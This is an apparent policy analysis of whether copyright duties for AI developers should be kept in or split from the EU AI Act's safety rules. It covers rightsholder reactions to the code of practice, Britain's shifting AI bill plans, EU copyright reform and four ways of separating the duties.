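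### Rightsholders reject the third draft

On 28 March 2025 a broad coalition of rightsholders opposed the third draft of the code. The coalition included the international federations of journalists, film producers and the recording industry (Meyer 2025, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*). They wrote in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft* that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft".

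The coalition's main objection was that the draft asked developers only to make "reasonable efforts" to avoid infringement, which copyright law forbids. It also objected that a developer could claim lawful access to a work just by respecting technical barriers and trying to avoid a short list of pirate sites. Developers had to obey only one kind of opt-out, robots.txt, and no longer had to disclose whether they obeyed any. The complaints procedure did not require them to resolve complaints.

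CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, reached the same verdict on the same day. In *From Bad to Worse* (2025), it complained that developers no longer needed assurances from a dataset's supplier and could just check the supplier's website. It also noted that the draft dealt with models that infringe repeatedly, which might imply that a single infringing copy was acceptable.

Other critics of the draft had different priorities. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, welcomed the new wording on access as a significant improvement. But it objected in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* that the opt-out and piracy measures covered only data gathered by crawling the web. They would not have applied when Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download large collections that included pirated books. The final code kept this limit.

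The drafters later addressed part of the coalition's complaint by replacing promised efforts with commitments, but they dropped the measure on third-party datasets. The March statement is therefore good evidence of what rightsholders would refuse, but weaker evidence of their view of the final text.

Safety advocates were also unhappy with the draft, as some of the Act's negotiators had shown by protesting days earlier, and firms still found it too burdensome. The drafters had weakened both the copyright and safety rules to satisfy industry, which alienated the two groups that wanted the rules without winning over the firms. The code survived partly because it needed approval from the Commission and the member states, not from its critics.

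### Why rightsholders want to stay in the AI Act

Rightsholders want new law, but they also want to keep their place in the AI Act. The coalition called the protection of authors' rights a key objective of the Act. In its March resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament wrote that the Act "cannot be complete without robust protection of copyright and related rights".

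Under the Act, a regulator can demand documents and impose fines at no cost to rightsholders. Without Article 53, rightsholders would have only the courts, where they would have to find the evidence themselves.

The Act also applies more easily than copyright law to models trained abroad. The Parliament wants to go further and bar a model from the EU market if its developer did not comply with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place.

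Authors also have good reason not to give up duties that already bind developers, because lawmakers can delete a duty with one amendment but may take years to replace it. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded paper for the Lisbon Council think tank, points out that changing the text-and-data-mining exception would take a full legislative cycle and then new national laws in every member state. Biga offers this delay as a reason to leave the exception alone, but it is also a reason to keep the existing duties.

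### Would the safety rules lose allies?

One objection to separation is that safety advocates would lose the support of a much larger constituency. According to Parliament's resolution, the cultural and creative sector employs around 8 million people. Few other groups of that size want strict rules for AI developers, and newspapers and musicians can get a minister's attention more easily than a small safety organisation.

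A counterargument is that rightsholders are unreliable allies on safety. In March 2025 they preferred having no code at all, which would have meant losing the safety chapter too, and their statement dealt only with copyright. Because they may reject a whole package over its copyright section, they can help defeat safety rules as well as support them.

The loss would also matter less in Europe now than in 2023, because the safety duties are already law and their opponents need a majority to weaken them. Keeping copyright and safety rules in one Act gives creators' allies some reason to defend it. But lawmakers can amend articles separately, so this protects the safety duties only if those allies also defend articles that do nothing for creators.

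### Would firms fight the next duty instead?

Another objection is that firms would shift their opposition to the most burdensome remaining duty, probably external evaluation. Microsoft's lobbying is a small test of this, because the company dropped most of its copyright complaints after the drafters softened that section.

Microsoft's list of safety requests did not grow in response, which counts against the idea that a firm has a fixed amount of opposition to divide among rules. The list did not shrink either, so it doesn't support separating copyright from safety rules. Microsoft seems to have judged each duty on its own. For a company like that, removing the copyright duties would end the copyright objections and leave the safety objections unchanged.

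Separating copyright from safety rules might win over a few firms for which one less burden would change the decision. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, is the obvious candidate. But firms can already sign that chapter alone, and Meta still refused it.

### Britain's AI bill

Britain tried keeping copyright and AI safety rules apart, then planned to join them, and then separated them again. The Labour government elected in July 2024 planned a safety bill, without copyright duties, that would have required companies to give their models to the AI Security Institute, the state's testing body.

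Ministers had already put the bill off several times by early 2025, because they feared a backlash from the new American administration. One source also said ministers worried about making Britain less attractive for AI research, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.

The government later added copyright to its plan. In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would prepare a broader bill covering safety, copyright and other issues. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, citing The Guardian, reported that this meant a delay of at least a year.

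The government was then in a bitter dispute with musicians and film-makers over its plan to let developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. According to Kochetkov's *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), its consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, of which 88% supported licensing in all cases and 3% supported the government's plan. Kochetkov reads this as a public mandate. But people chose whether to respond, so the figures are probably a better measure of how well creators had organised than of public opinion.

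Reports that the safety bill was delayed to add copyright are therefore accurate but incomplete. Adding copyright probably delayed the bill further, but it had already stalled, and fear of Washington would have remained even if Kyle had kept the bill narrow.

In March 2026 the UK government dropped its preferred opt-out plan and declined to legislate on copyright for the time being, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Copyright In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave AI and intellectual property to different ministers. Safety policy then began to advance, and on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained no new powers, timetable or obligations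 on developers.

Later that month the government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, proposed amendments on legal powers for the AI Security Institute. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a struggle within the government to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

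The events of July 2026 explain this sequence at least as well as the separation of copyright from safety rules does. The members of the Lords who wanted stronger powers cited the attack on Hugging Face, and ministers avoided a fight over a new bill by using an existing one.

Rightsholders made much less progress. They were due to meet developers and regulators at a summit in Manchester on 30 October and unveil the non-binding "Manchester Principles". Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) paraphrases the draft as calling for permission, attribution and remedies that make "compliance cheaper than breach".

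Lewis Silkin also explains why Britain's strong copyright law has done so little for British creators. The government's report concluded that developing a model in Britain without permission is likely to infringe copyright at several stages. But the major developers mostly train elsewhere, and the Court of Appeal will probably not decide before 2027 whether bringing a model trained abroad into the country infringes. Britain also has no equivalent of Article 53 that creators could rely on instead.

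### Copyright reform in Brussels

The EU has also started a separate process for copyright, but it has kept the copyright duties in the AI Act. The process began with a Commission consultation, from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, on which machine-readable signals developers should obey when a website opts out of AI training.

CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement. CMS explained that the Commission plans to broker a general agreement, publish a list of accepted protocols and update it at least every two years. The Commission was still working towards that agreement when it answered Parliament's resolution some months later. A developer that signs the Copyright chapter therefore promises to follow a list whose contents it cannot yet know. Holding these talks in a separate forum keeps them away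 from the safety chapter, but leaves firms unsure what the copyright commitment will cost.

Parliament's resolution would raise that cost considerably. Axel Voss, whose plan to make companies ask permission had failed in 2023, led work on it. Members called for a new legal framework for licensing and for a list of every protected work used in training, whereas the present template accepts a general description.

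Parliament also wants a rebuttable presumption of use. If a developer had not fully met its transparency duties, a court would assume that it had used the claimant's work unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer that lost would also pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs. Mondaq reports that the French Senate adopted a bill with a similar presumption on 8 April 2026.

Separating copyright from safety would not end the argument over copyright. It might lead to harsher duties than those in the AI Act, because the Act was a compromise and a separate law would start from creators' demands. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports industry warnings that Parliament's proposals could impose crippling burdens on European technology companies.

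The European Commission has been more careful. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promised to review the 2019 copyright directive and described a study of an opt-out registry. The registry would recognise a song or picture from a digital fingerprint of its content, so an opt-out could still apply when the work appears on another website.

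*Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for evidence on the directive on 18 May 2026 but chose to prepare a separate "targeted initiative" instead of reopening a text that had caused a fierce political fight. The new law would be a "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation", according to *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026), a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright office.

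A further consultation closed on 3 November. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists the options under consultation, including an opt-out registry, duties on crawlers to identify themselves, record keeping, independent audits, disclosure in court and a presumption of use. The Commission stressed that it had not chosen among them.

Germany and ten other EU countries asked for new copyright legislation in a paper ahead of a culture ministers' meeting, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported on 17 November. Three days later the group had 15 members, including France, according to mobiFlip's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). In December, 13 states led by Germany asked the Commission to consider a legal right to payment for creators whose work trains AI models, according to Refresher's *Zarábajú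 miliardy na cudzej práci*, which cites the AFP news agency.

Passing a law in the Council, where governments vote, takes at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. But support from culture ministers does not commit a whole government. Ámbito's *Once países de la Unión Europea piden una ley* reports that economy ministries usually put the growth of technology companies first. It also reports that the Commission plans to present its legislative package in the second quarter of 2027.

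Developers are preparing for this dispute. Biga's Meta-funded paper defends the current opt-out as a middle course. It estimates that an exception with no opt-outs would add €1.2 trillion to EU output by 2035, and that the opt-out model preserves €942 billion of this compared with a duty to obtain licences. The remaining €258 billion is the estimated loss from letting creators opt out. Because these two figures add up to the full €1.2 trillion, the central estimate gives a licensing system none of the gain. That result depends on a strong assumption about how much licensing would slow AI down.

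### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI gave lawmakers a chance to remove copyright from the Act, but they kept it. On 7 May 2026 the negotiators kept the original dates for the copyright and transparency duties in Article 53, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* (2026).

The omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, separating them from the rules for general-purpose models, but it did not separate copyright from safety. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities for a heavier compliance burden than expected. Developers of general-purpose models already had a code and a template by then, so they could not use the same excuse. Industry had also lobbied for delay, so the official reason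 may not be the only one.

In another respect, the omnibus tied copyright and safety more closely together. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model therefore deals with one office about the model's training data, the model's systemic risks and the chatbot. If a copyright dispute damages the company's relations with that office, it could now affect supervision of the chatbot too.

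### Does documenting training data make a model safer?

If training-data records help to prevent harm, moving them all into copyright law would weaken the safety rules. The omnibus partly supports this objection. It bans AI systems that generate images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. Its preamble lists data cleaning as a possible safeguard, along with training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output.

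Lawmakers accept that training data affects what harm a model can do. But a company makes a model safer by cleaning the data, not by publishing a list of websites. Records help safety when they let a regulator check the cleaning, for instance by showing which filter the company used, how much material it removed and how often it missed something. The training-data summary touches on this only in its short section on illegal content.

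Parliament's resolution states more broadly that high-quality datasets free of pirated material are essential for trustworthy output, but it gives no evidence. A lawful dataset is not necessarily safe, since a model could learn more dangerous information from a licensed microbiology textbook than from a pirated novel.

Authors and safety regulators need different records. An author wants to know whether a particular book was in the training data, while a regulator worried about biological weapons wants to know what dangerous material remained after filtering. Lawmakers could keep the requirement for filtering records in the safety rules and move disclosure of individual works to copyright law. Developers would save little staff time, since they would need an inventory of their data for both, but they could keep the safety records confidential.

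### Four ways of separating the duties

Lawmakers could put copyright and safety duties in separate laws or in separate chapters of one code, or have them take effect on different dates. They could also keep the duties together but have developers disclose their training data in confidence.

| Option | Effect on developers | Effect on rightsholders | Effect on safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate laws | No copyright supervision by the AI Office, but possibly a stricter copyright law | Loss of a regulator and its fines, unless the new law provides them | Free of copyright disputes, but with fewer allies |
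| Separate chapters | Freedom to endorse safety alone, with the same legal duties | Fewer commitments from firms, but no loss of legal rights | One extra signatory so far, xAI |
| Staggered dates | More time before copyright duties begin | No information about models trained in the meantime | An earlier start than copyright |
| Confidential disclosure | Better protection for trade secrets, but not necessarily from lawsuits | Possibly an answer about each work, but no public list | Little direct change |

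Separate laws would be fairer to rightsholders if lawmakers kept the AI Act's copyright duties in force until the replacement took effect. Repealing them earlier would give developers a reason to stall the new law, because they would be free of those duties until it arrived.

A presumption of use could do much of what the training-data summary does. Companies could no longer avoid lawsuits by staying silent, because silence would make them easier to sue, and courts could apply the rule without the AI Office. Companies would still have to keep good records to prove that they had not used a work. Developers would fight the change hard, and Biga's paper already counts a presumption among the barriers to data that the present system avoids.

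Staggered dates are simpler, but they would give developers more time to ask for another postponement. Rightsholders would also wait while companies trained new models, and a summary that arrives two years later may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

Confidential disclosure addresses the complaint about trade secrets. Britain's Lord Holmes proposed a version in a private member's bill in March 2025, under which developers would report all third-party data and intellectual property to a new AI Authority. In the European Parliament's version, developers would document their use of protected works to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office. The intermediary would check the records and tell rightsholders when their works were used. Competitors would not see the full inventory, but a novelist could find out that a company had used her book, which the present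 template allows the company to leave unnamed.

Developers' reactions to this option would show whether they worry more about trade secrets or lawsuits. A company that mainly wants to protect trade secrets should prefer a confidential inventory to the list of domains it must now publish, while one that mainly fears lawsuits should prefer the public list, because it leaves out most works, so most of their owners would never learn that they had a claim.
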